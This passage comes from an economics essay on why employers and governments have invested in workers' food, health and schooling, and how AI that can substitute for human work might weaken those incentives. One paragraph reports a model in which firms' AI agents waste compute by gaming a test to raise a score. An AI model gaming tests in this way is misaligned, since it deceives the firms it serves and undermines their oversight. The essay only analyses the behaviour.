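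Firms may keep buying these programs because they believe the older studies, because they want to offer a perk, or because the programs attract people who are already healthy. Before the Illinois program began, employees who later joined had medical costs $1,384 a year lower than those who didn't. Jones and colleagues calculated that the program would pay for itself if it raised the share of such employees on the staff by 4.3 percentage points. They found no sign that the program affected who stayed, but their calculation shows how a firm can profit from having healthy workers without making anyone healthier, since choosing healthy workers may be cheaper than treating sick ones.

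### Robots and workers' health

Machines can also improve workers' health by taking over dangerous tasks, whatever the employer's motive for buying them. In a 2022 study, Rania Gihleb and colleagues estimated that American workplaces had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers where exposure to industrial robots was one standard deviation higher. But deaths related to drugs and alcohol increased in the same areas.

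Research from China also links robots to both better and worse outcomes for workers. *Green workspace and urban health* (2024) found that workers in cities with more robots gave their workplaces slightly better scores for safety and pollution. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) found that manufacturing workers in regions with more robots had more chronic illness and slightly worse mental health, and were more negative about how their health was changing. Results for people outside manufacturing were mixed. Both papers' findings can be true, because a factory can become safer while its workers grow more worried about losing their jobs.

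Job insecurity is a common explanation for automation's effects on workers' health in the studies that *Sick of Robots* (2025) reviews. In Norway, fear of robots may have lowered job satisfaction, especially among people doing routine work. In Taiwan, workers in occupations at high risk of automation reported less control over their jobs and more work-related injuries and disease. The Taiwanese result may reflect the jobs themselves more than the threat of automation, since firms have good reason to automate work that injures people.

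A robot that takes over a dangerous task prevents injuries and reduces the employer's losses from them. It may also make the remaining workers easier to replace, which would weaken the employer's reason to treat any harm that still occurs. Studies that measure only injuries do not capture this second effect or the health of people who have left the factory.

### Workers who were cheap to replace

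Convict leasing in the American South is an extreme case of low replacement cost. After the Civil War, Southern states rented out prisoners, most of them Black, to mines, railroads and plantations. The companies had paid nothing to buy or train these workers, and when one died they could usually get another from the state. A Southern delegate to an 1883 charities conference said that an owner could afford a doctor for a valuable slave, but nobody owned the convicts: "One dies, get another." The historian Matthew Mancini used the phrase as the title of his 1996 history of the system.

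Nearly 20 percent of Alabama's leased prisoners died in the first two years, 35 percent in the third and more than 40 percent in the fourth, according to Douglas Blackmon's *Slavery by Another Name* (2008). David Oshinsky's *Worse Than Slavery* (1996) reports that 126 of Mississippi's 735 Black convicts died in 1882, or 17 percent, compared with 2 of its 83 white convicts. Low replacement cost cannot explain that difference, because white prisoners were no more expensive to replace. Racism affected which prisoners did the deadliest work and how much the state cared when they died.

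The delegate's picture of slavery was also too flattering. An enslaved man who could do a full day's field work sold for well over $1,000 by the late 1850s, and owners sometimes protected that investment. On an Alabama steamboat, the journalist Frederick Law Olmsted saw Irish laborers doing the dangerous part of loading cotton. The mate told him that slaves were worth too much to risk, while nobody lost anything if an Irishman broke his back. But owners had this reason to protect mainly the people who could work. The economic historian Richard Steckel found that enslaved children were extremely short and died at about twice the rate of free children. They grew quickly in their teens, once they had begun to work and owners fed them better.

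Before Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, many sugar planters in its Caribbean colonies thought it cheaper to buy new captives from Africa than to raise children. Once they could no longer import replacements, planters had more reason to keep enslaved people alive and encourage births. Even so, deaths still exceeded births in most of the sugar colonies until emancipation in the 1830s. The higher cost of replacing enslaved people also gave owners no reason to free them.

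Working horses are a looser comparison, because people can vote, own land and learn another trade. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Farmers had fed and sheltered the animals because they needed their work, and bred far fewer after tractors, trucks and cars took over most of it.

### When being needed makes things worse

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows why workers can instead be least safe when employers need them most. In its model, an employer can spend money on force, such as guards or police help, to make workers accept a worse deal than they otherwise would.

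Suppose that spending $2 on force lets an employer pay a worker $5 less for each success. A worker who fails gets no pay anyway, so force saves money only when the worker succeeds. If the worker succeeds 30 percent of the time, force saves $1.50 on average, which is less than it costs, but at 60 percent it saves $3 and is worth buying. If the price of the product rises, the employer wants more effort, which brings more successes, so force becomes profitable when the worker's labor is more valuable.

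Better outside options reduce coercion. The employer has to offer more to keep the worker, so it settles for less effort and gains less from using force. A shortage of labor can therefore increase or reduce coercion, because it raises the price of what workers produce and improves their outside options. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that it increases coercion only if the price effect is larger. This helps reconcile two accounts of European history. Some historians argue that feudalism declined in the West because scarce workers could find better terms elsewhere, while the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labor encouraged landowners to tie peasants to the land, as in Russia.

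The model also suggests that a market in slaves makes enslaved people worse off. A high price gives the buyer a reason to keep an enslaved person alive, but the highest bidder is likely to be whoever can extract the most work.

Employers can also use the law to worsen workers' alternatives. After slavery ended in the British West Indies in 1838, many freed people could make a living by farming small plots. Dippel, Greif and Trefler, in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, describe how plantation owners lobbied governments to evict and imprison people who farmed land without title. The planters needed as much labor as before, so they had a motive to make independent farming harder.

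Free workers in Britain faced a milder form of coercion. Until 1875, it was a crime for a worker to break an employment contract, according to INET's *Between free and forced labor*, an article on research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman. They found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for textiles, iron and coal increased. Employers used the courts to keep workers from leaving for better pay when they needed them most. After Parliament abolished the penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions. Being needed protects workers who are free to leave and have somewhere else to go, but it can be dangerous for others.

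### Health that doesn't affect work

Even an employer that needs its workers and can't coerce them has a financial stake in only part of their health. At Debswana, workers with HIV missed no more days than their colleagues until about a year before they started treatment, although the virus had been damaging their immune systems for years. A company that watched only its absence records would have seen no reason to help them before then. It would also see no reason to help a worker whose back hurts all day but doesn't slow the work, or one whose job leaves them too tired in the evening to play with their children.

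An employer's financial interest in a worker's health also ends when the worker leaves. Debswana gave departing workers three months of drugs and helped them find another program, which was considerate but far short of lifelong treatment. Some work-related harm also appears late. Silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing rock dust, can take more than ten years to develop, by which time the miner may have left or retired. Unless the mining company can be made to compensate sick miners, it gains little from preventing the disease.

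Families matter to the employer only when their health affects the worker or the company has agreed to cover them. At the South African coal company, treating workers saved about 6 percent of the total cost of HIV under the existing policy, and universal treatment of workers would have saved about 9 percent. Also treating one relative for each worker on the drugs would have reduced the saving to about 1 percent. Malaria control helps families more, because a mine can't easily protect its workers from mosquitoes without also protecting their neighbors. At the Sadiola gold mine in Mali, the company's program included the surrounding villages, and malaria cases fell by 70 percent within two years after spraying resumed.

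## What changes when AI can do the same work

Employers' reasons to provide workers with food, training and medical care depend on what it would cost to get the work done some other way. The usual alternative has been another person, who also has to eat, learn the job and stay well. A machine needs none of this, so an employer that can buy the same work from a machine may stop spending on people altogether. For a single firm, we can calculate how cheap the machine must be for this to happen. The threshold may differ for a whole economy, because the price of a machine's work depends on what else the machine could be doing.

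### One employer and a machine

The nutrition model needs only one addition to cover this case. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. As before, a single employer hires people who spend their whole wage on food, and someone who eats I dollars' worth a day completes √(I − 4) tasks. The employer can now also buy a machine that does a task for p dollars. It has more tasks than its workers can finish, so jobs are plentiful and the machine does the rest. Each task that a worker completes saves the employer p dollars, so a worker with a wage of w and no other income brings it a gain of

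p√(w − 4) − w

This gain is largest when

w = 4 + p²/4

| Machine's price per task | Wage | Tasks per day | Employer's gain per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $13.00 | 3.0 | $5.00 |
| $5 | $10.25 | 2.5 | $2.25 |
| $4 | $8.00 | 2.0 | $0 |
| Just below $4 | No one hired | – | – |

As the machine's price falls from $6 to $4, the employer gradually cuts the wage, as it did when the value of a task fell. When the price drops just below $4, the employer stops hiring people who have no other income.

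Where jobs are scarce, workers would get no warning before a machine replaced them. An employer with fewer tasks than its workers could do already pays $8, the wage at which each task costs least. Its workers would see no change as the machine's price fell from $6 to $4.01, but they would all lose their jobs when it reached $3.99.

Extra food still makes people more productive below the threshold. Another dollar's worth of food would let someone living on $8 a day do about a quarter of a task more, which is worth 75 cents if the machine's price is $3 per task. But the employer can no longer recover the $4 that goes on upkeep before the person can do any work.

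In this model, someone who gets $3 a day from a plot of land remains worth hiring for much longer, because the wage has to cover only $1 of upkeep. The employer pays this person $5 when the machine costs $4 a task and $2 when it costs $2, and stops hiring only when the machine costs less than $2. Someone whose own income covers all their upkeep is worth hiring at any machine price, but if the machine costs $1 a task, the best wage for the employer to offer is 25 cents a day. Few people who could already feed themselves would take such a job.

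Expenses that don't get the employer any more work raise the price at which it would switch to machines. If it also had to pay $1 a day to insure each worker, it would switch once a machine could do a task for less than about $4.47. Making an employer pay for a worker's protection can therefore lead it to replace the worker sooner, much as the wage premiums that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied made jobs more profitable to automate.

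### When compute can do everything

The single employer takes the machine's price as given, but in a whole economy that price depends on the supply of *compute*, the computing resources and energy used to run AI systems. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages as compute becomes abundant. He assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that there is *full substitution*, meaning AI and robots can perform every economically valuable task at some finite cost.

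Restrepo expects some work, such as a therapist's, to take a finite but enormous amount of compute, because the machine has to make up for the missing human touch. Whether anyone would use compute for such work depends on what else that compute could produce.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* is essential for growth, so its price would rise without limit if the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy kept growing. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, delivering goods and advancing science. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising very far. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists as examples.

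In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose AI produced the energy while only people made deliveries. More compute would produce more energy, but the number of deliveries would still depend on the number of people. The price of a delivery would rise until it was worth using compute for deliveries as well. The price of handmade pottery might never rise that far, so it could remain work that only people do.

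Once AI can do every bottleneck task, an hour of human work is worth the compute that it frees for other uses. If we leave out the supplementary work that only people do, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount of human skill, c is the compute needed to replace one unit of skill, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines now add to each other's output, whereas before full substitution they may have multiplied it.

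We can see the difference by comparing an economy where Y = √(QH) with one where Y = Q + H. Both have 100 units of human skill, and each unit earns its marginal product. The *labor share* is the fraction of national income paid as wages.

| Economy | Compute | Output | Marginal product of skill | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(QH) | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| √(QH) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
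| Q + H | 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| Q + H | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | About 1% |

In the multiplicative economy, a hundredfold increase in compute makes each unit of skill ten times as valuable, because people and compute are complements. In the additive economy, the same increase leaves the value of people's skill unchanged, and nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute.

### What is left of the return to welfare

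Full substitution ends this complementarity, but healthier or better-trained people still produce more. Suppose a health program raises a worker's skill from 1 unit to 1.1. In the multiplicative economy, this adds 0.05 to output when compute is 100 and 0.5 when compute is 10,000. In the additive economy, it adds 0.1 in both cases. If the program costs 0.2 per worker, it becomes profitable in the multiplicative economy once compute passes 1,600, but no amount of compute makes it profitable in the additive economy.

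Improving workers' welfare still makes them more productive, but the value of that gain is capped, because nobody will pay more for a worker's extra output than for the compute that could produce it. If AI made medicine cheaper, the same program might still be profitable. In the additive economy, it would be profitable once its cost fell below 0.1.

Even then, the employer might not gain from workers' better health. In Restrepo's model, wages equal marginal products, so workers receive the whole return on it, as they do on general training in Becker's theory.

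If AI could do everything except one essential kind of work, pay for that work would keep rising as compute grew, and employers would have more reason than ever to keep the people who did it healthy. In Restrepo's model, what happens to their pay once AI can do that work too depends on what had been delaying automation. If firms had plenty of compute but lacked a good enough algorithm, wages would drop to the cost of replacing the workers' skill as soon as the algorithm arrived. If the algorithm already existed but compute was scarce, firms would automate the work only when wages had risen to that cost, so there would be no sudden drop.

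The labor share could also take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. His long-run result relies on a speculative estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Operations per second don't reliably show how much compute a job takes, so AI could overtake people much sooner or later than this comparison suggests.

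### Why total wages need not fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI could do any of the work. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, their output there would be worth their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been producing, which is worth their current wages. In a competitive economy that already gets as much output as it can, the move can't raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

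This result is about total wages, so some people's wages could fall a long way while others' rose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land, they would have to outbid AI companies for it, and they might no longer be able to afford their old way of life. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, but adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise.

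### Wages below subsistence

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) describe two versions of *economic redundancy*. In the strong version, machines can do every task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. In the weak version, some work still requires people, but so little that the market wage is below subsistence. They give the example of an economy that needs someone to switch on the machines every morning. That person's work is essential, but it doesn't raise other people's wages.

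In the strong version, as at the $4 threshold, what a person can produce no longer covers the cost of their upkeep. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if the cost of machines halves every two years, a machine that starts at $1 billion would take about 40 years to fall to $1,000, the subsistence cost of a person who could do the same work. If that pace holds, even a very high starting price would protect workers for decades at most.

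*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains why machines might become this cheap relative to food. If AI can do any job, building more of it is like adding workers to the economy. Resources such as land and energy may not grow with the workforce, so each new worker would have less to work with and add less to output.

Suppose an economy has 100 people and 100 units of land. Its output is √(100N), where N is the number of workers, human or machine.

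| Machine workers | Output | Wage | Rent per unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 525 | 250 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

If people need 0.20 to live, they can't live on their wages once there are more than 525 machine workers. When only people work, wages have a floor, because if they stay below subsistence, people die and the smaller workforce pushes pay up again. Barnett points out that this floor disappears if machines can keep working for less than people need to buy food.

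Landowners do very well in this economy. If each of the 100 people owned one unit of land, each would have an income of 5.05 in the last row, compared with 1.00 at the start. Barnett therefore limits his argument to wages. People could live comfortably on other income, but only if they owned assets that paid dividends, or if they received benefits or charity.

Better technology could also restore wages. If it made everything in the economy ten times as productive, the wage in the last row would return to 0.50. Barnett thinks AI may speed up innovation enough to keep wages high for many years, but that scarcity will push them down once innovation slows. He thinks it must slow eventually, because even 1 percent growth a year would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive after 30,000 years, which he considers physically impossible.

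He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The 20-year figure has to rest on his short-run argument, in which physical capital is the scarce resource, because a limit that we might reach in thousands of years is no reason to expect a crash within 20. He observes that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a monumental task. But he also calls this argument imprecise, because AI could help to build the railroads, so the one-in-three figure is best read as a guess.

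The effect of scarce land on wages depends on how much production relies on land. In the example, landowners receive half of all income. If they received 10 percent, a hundredfold increase in the workforce would cut wages by about 37 percent instead of 90 percent. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so he expects this effect to be weak until the economy is very different from today's. The share could grow if scarce materials proved hard to replace.

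### Competition for tools

Trammell shows that wages can fall even where land is no constraint, if workers and machines compete for capital. Suppose capital can either run fully automated factories, where each unit produces A units of output, or serve as tools for workers, where a worker with x units produces √x. Owners of capital will supply tools only until the next unit earns as much as it would in an automated factory. Each worker then has 1/(4A²) units of tools and earns 1/(4A), so wages fall as A rises.

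If A is 0.5, a worker has one unit of tools and earns 0.5. If automated factories become ten times as productive, a worker has a hundredth as many tools and earns 0.05, even though the economy as a whole is much richer and workers are as skilled as before. Restrepo's proof does not cover this case because workers in a zone without AI would still have to rent tools, and capital now costs ten times as much.

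Wages need not fall if the tools workers use improve as fast as automated factories do, so economic theory doesn't settle whether full substitution would lower wages. In Trammell's analysis, wages rise if people remain slightly better than machines at something and the same kind of capital serves both as workers' tools and as automated factories. They fall if machines are perfect substitutes for people and some other resource is scarce. Many people find one of these outcomes obvious, but Trammell thinks they often haven't noticed their assumptions.

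### The race between automation and investment

Wages could also collapse before AI can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models production as many small tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do the simpler ones, and progress in AI keeps increasing the share they can do. If there are four units of machines for every unit of labor, for example, people are scarce and earn more than machines until machines can do 80 percent of the tasks. Beyond that point, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some of them have to do work that a machine could also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

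Investment moves this threshold. With nine units of machines for every unit of labor, people stay scarce until machines can do 90 percent of the tasks. Automation therefore lowers wages while investment in more machines raises them, and the path of wages depends on which proceeds faster.

Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of the race. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise at first, then collapse as full automation approaches. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but the rest are much harder to automate. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. If a fixed share of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year and there is always some work left for people, wages keep rising.

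The last result changes when production needs a scarce material. If 10 percent of income goes to that material, wages peak after about ten years and labor is no longer scarce after 25, even though only people can do some tasks. Automating research has the opposite effect, and in one version it makes wages grow faster and faster. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them in a single model, so their simulations don't show which would be stronger.

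Trammell also disputes how low wages would go. He argues that Korinek and Suh estimate this by starting from an equation that fits today's economy, then letting people and machines become perfect substitutes while holding one of its parameters fixed. He sees no particular reason to fix that parameter, and says fixing a different one could give almost any wage. His objection doesn't challenge the idea of the race, but it means that wages could "collapse" to a tolerable level or to a hopeless one.

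### Work that people want people to do

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Korinek and Juelfs call these *nostalgic jobs* and give priests, judges and lawmakers as possible examples. They say such jobs will last only if people can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans even when machines do the job better, and have enough income to pay for human work.

Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. Restrepo is less hopeful because, in his model, people can keep doing supplementary work permanently, but its pay can't exceed the cost of having AI do it, so that pay doesn't grow with the economy. They disagree because Korinek and Suh assume society can refuse automation at any price, while Restrepo believes that enough compute would overcome almost any preference for human workers. He asks whether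 parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His example is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where human involvement is a large part of what people pay for.

New kinds of jobs protect workers less when AI can do those jobs too. Korinek and Juelfs cite research showing that 63.5 percent of US employment in 2018 was in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. In the past, only people could do most of the new work. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities, such as reading, judging and deciding, so an AI with all of these abilities could do a new job as soon as it appeared.

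### Comparative advantage

Another common reply is that people would keep their jobs because of *comparative advantage*. Two parties can gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in a day, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The AI gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so it is efficient for the person to cook. But if the AI rents for $100 a day, it can supply meals for $1 each, so the person can't earn more than $10 a day. If the rent falls to $10, the person can earn at most $1 a day, which isn't enough to buy $4 worth of food, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

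*On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. The post compares people to horses, whose numbers have fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 percent in Europe. Korinek and Juelfs add that trade theory usually takes each country's workforce as given, so it doesn't address whether workers earn enough to live on.

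Comparative advantage would help people more if compute stayed expensive. If the AI in the example rented for $1,000 a day because its reports were valuable, a cook could earn up to $100. People often ask why anyone would hire a human when a robot could do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's work, it might be worth as much as a day's work and priced accordingly. This reply fails if electricity and compute become so plentiful that their prices fall anyway. People's pay therefore depends less on how good AI is than on whether the supply of AI grows faster than demand for it.

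### How far substitution has gone

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, there should be fewer office jobs, since AI can do the most there. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, found such a shortfall. It estimated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

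More than half of the missing jobs are therefore jobs that were never added, so their number depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many firms had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it.

The shortfall in workers came mostly from reduced hiring, as did the fall in young people's employment. AI could explain this, because firms have already paid to train their current staff. Keeping an experienced worker may cost less than using AI, while hiring and training a new one costs more. But firms also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone in an ordinary slowdown, so the pattern doesn't show that AI is the cause. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021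 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. This makes AI a more likely explanation, though the difference is small.

Software is a better place to look for substitution, because AI has changed programming so much and researchers can observe the work in detail. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes developers made by 40 percent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

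Much less of this reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that the same developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. Someone still had to decide what to build, check the code and approve it. From these figures, they estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. It is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and very large if they are interchangeable.

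As a rough illustration of what 0.25 means, suppose AI and human effort matter equally at the start, each is at a level of 1, and output is also 1. If the AI's contribution rises by 180 percent while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24 percent. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26 percent. The same 180 percent rise more than doubles the marginal product of human effort, from 0.5 to about 1.19. This is close to Restrepo's economy before full substitution, where more compute makes people more valuable. An employer in this position has more reason to keep its developers healthy and willing to stay.

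There are two reasons not to rely on this for long. First, the estimate describes the tools that developers had by early 2026, and AI that could also review and approve code would remove the bottleneck. Second, part of the bottleneck may lie outside the firm. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in overall app use. If users' attention is the limit, a firm can profit from AI by making the same amount of software with fewer developers. Many developers might then lose their jobs, even if each one who remained became more valuable.

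Complementarity between people and AI may also help firms control their AI agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents value profit but also a score that they can raise by wasting compute, for example by gaming a test. When agents across the economy waste more compute, they do less useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to waste less. This restraint weakens as AI takes over tasks from people, because wages then matter less to profits. Even so, in an example with invented values, lowering the labor share from 65 to 55 percent reduces the share of compute wasted from 11.4 to 6.6 percent. The higher reward for useful AI work outweighs the weaker restraint as long as firms don't install more AI. In the same example, wages fall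 by 11 percent while output rises by 5 percent.

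## Why states invest in schooling and public health

Governments pay for a lot of schooling and medical care that no employer has reason to buy. A firm that teaches a child to read gets nothing back if the child later works elsewhere, but a government can tax the higher earnings wherever the child later works. The government may also gain stronger soldiers, and factory owners gain workers who can follow written instructions. These benefits give states and the rich a selfish reason to invest in ordinary people, and AI could weaken that reason much as it weakens employers' reasons to care for their workers.

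How much people would lose depends on whether such benefits were why states built schools and clinics. Historians and economists disagree about states' reasons, and their explanations lead to different predictions.

### Capital that needed skill

Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that capitalists backed public schooling to protect their own profits. In their account, as capitalists accumulated machines, each new machine earned less unless workers became more skilled, so educating workers eventually became profitable. Karl Marx had instead expected falling profits to make owners exploit workers more, until the workers revolted.

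The argument holds only if skill and machines are complements, poor families can't borrow to pay for school, and each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skill than the year before. The same money then produces more skill when it is spread across many children, so owners would support schools for everyone instead of training a few foremen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that output is √(KH), where K is the amount of machinery and H is the total skill of the workforce. Owners and workers each receive half of the output. The owners could spend 20 on schools, which would raise H from 100 to 130, and put the rest of their wealth into machines.

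| Economy | Owners' wealth | Owners' income without schools | Owners' income with schools | Workers' income without schools | Workers' income with schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(KH) | 50 | 35 | 31 | 35 | 31 |
| √(KH) | 400 | 100 | 111 | 100 | 111 |
| K + H | 400 | 400 | 380 | 100 | 130 |

Schools make everyone worse off when owners have only 50 to invest, because the economy needs that money more for machines, but the same schools make everyone better off when owners have 400. In Galor and Moav's full model, educated workers eventually earn enough to save and own capital themselves, and class divisions fade.

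The last row is the additive economy from the previous section, in which machines can do all the work people do. Schools still raise total output, from 500 to 510, but the workers receive the whole benefit and the owners lose the 20 they spent. Owners who had supported schools out of self-interest would now oppose them. Galor and Moav note in a footnote that the two classes agree about school taxes only in a special case, and that workers want higher school taxes than owners do if machines can replace skill more easily than in their main model.

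English history fits part of this account. In 1841 fewer than 5 percent of male workers had jobs that strictly required reading. As industry needed more skill, the share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900. Some manufacturers asked for public schools because they faced the problem that Becker later described. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who founded schools "would be doing it in order that others may reap the benefit".

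Galor and Moav also use the order of events to argue that workers did not win these schools by voting. The Education Act of 1870 made the government responsible for elementary schooling, and workers became a majority of voters in most counties only after 1884. But a reform in 1867 had already nearly doubled the electorate. The politician Robert Lowe, who had opposed that reform, told Parliament that it would now have to persuade "our future masters to learn their letters". Workers' votes could therefore have influenced the Act before they were a majority. Their votes probably also affected who paid for the schools, since nearly all elementary schools stopped charging fees in 1891, after workers had gained those majorities.

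### The vote on the 1902 Education Act

Galor and Moav's statistical test uses the final House of Commons vote on the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. In their data, 221 members voted for it, 115 voted against and 226 did not vote. If industry's need for skilled workers led to the reform, members from counties with more skilled industry should have been more likely to support it.

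Members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to vote for the 1902 Education Act, even after Galor and Moav accounted for each county's income and religion. Religion mattered because the Act gave the Church of England a role in schooling, which many other Protestants resented. The same members' votes on an income tax bill that year showed no such pattern.

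Conservatives supported the Act by 155 votes to 3, while Liberals opposed it by 98 to 19. Accounting for party reduces the estimated effect of skilled industry on the vote by more than a third and leaves it only weakly significant. Galor and Moav reply that counties with skilled industry were more likely to elect Conservatives, so industry may have influenced the vote partly through which party won seats.

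A bigger problem is that their measure of skilled industry includes shops, banks and the professions as well as engineering. Counties with many of these jobs also had many middle-class parents, who may have wanted secondary schools for their own children. The vote is therefore better evidence of demand for schooling in counties with many skilled jobs than of demand from factory owners.

Galor and Moav's own description of the United States shows that schooling can spread without much help from capitalists. Towns paid for their own schools, and an employer had little reason to support them because pupils could move away. Even so, enrollment in public secondary schools grew seventyfold between 1870 and 1950.

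### Recruits and school meals

Armies need capable people more directly than owners of capital do. When Britain went to war with the Boer republics of South Africa in 1899, many volunteers were too unhealthy to fight. The journalist Arnold White reported that 11,000 men had volunteered in the Manchester district by July 1900. The army rejected 8,000 of them, and only 1,200 of the rest met its full physical standard.

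These figures made the population look sicker than it was, because volunteers tended to be poor and out of work. They alarmed politicians anyway. In 1904 a government committee found no proof that the nation's health was getting worse, but recommended feeding schoolchildren and giving them medical examinations. Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and made medical inspections compulsory in 1907.

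The army's needs don't fully explain the school meals bill. A newly elected Labour member introduced it, and labor organizations had campaigned for it. Even after the scare, more than half of local authorities had no meals program in 1912.

A 2019 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that countries tended to expand primary education when they faced a military rival. Drago and Laine give a much older example of how weapons affect whom rulers need in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about AI's effect on ordinary people's power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and Drago and Laine report that power became less concentrated and inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change by letting a state fight with very few people.

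Rich countries have kept investing in public health even as their military need for healthy citizens has declined. In 1946 the US Congress described its national school lunch program "as a measure of national security". The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, but the program still feeds tens of millions of children. A welfare program can evidently outlive the military need that helped create it. But the government still depended on these children as future workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer from this example what happens when the state's other needs disappear as well.

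### Schooling for obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan attributes mass schooling to rulers who, frightened by rebellion, used primary schools to teach the next generation to accept authority.

Paglayan's evidence includes enrollment in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. In countries where a civil war broke out under an undemocratic government, about 20 percent of children were in primary school just before the war. Twenty years later, enrollment was about 11 percentage points higher than she estimates it would have been without the war. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments were not reacting to just any emergency. She acknowledges that other changes after civil wars could have raised enrollment.

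She examines motives more closely in Chile, where bills to create a national school system had failed in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 rebels in the mining province of Atacama fought the central government for months. Soon after defeating them, President Manuel Montt blamed the "evil passions and ignorance of the masses" and urged Congress to pass a school law, which it did in 1860.

The government then expanded schooling fastest in Atacama. It did much less in neighboring Coquimbo, where it had put down the rebels easily. Coquimbo was also a mining province, so the industry's need for skilled workers probably doesn't explain the difference. The new schools taught Catholic doctrine, although the rebels had wanted the Church kept out of government, so the government probably wasn't trying to win the rebels over.

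Some rulers even tried to limit what pupils could do with their education. *Obedience School*, Econlib's 2025 review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey*, quotes her account of Prussia, where the king worried that educated peasants would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that would not help them get jobs there. A government that wanted only to make its people more productive would not have done this.

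Galor and Moav quote the same king's worry about peasants leaving to become secretaries, but take it as a sign that rulers knew education was more valuable in towns. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because they accept that Prussia and other countries first built schools for religious, political and military reasons, and claim only that industry became the main force later. They also count punctuality and discipline among the skills that factories needed, so schools that taught obedience could have suited both rulers and factory owners.

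Neither fear of rebellion nor pressure from industry explains the growth of public schooling in the United States very well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, another review of Paglayan's book, points out that almost all white men could already vote when the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s. The Civil War did not lead to the kind of centralized school-building that Paglayan found elsewhere.

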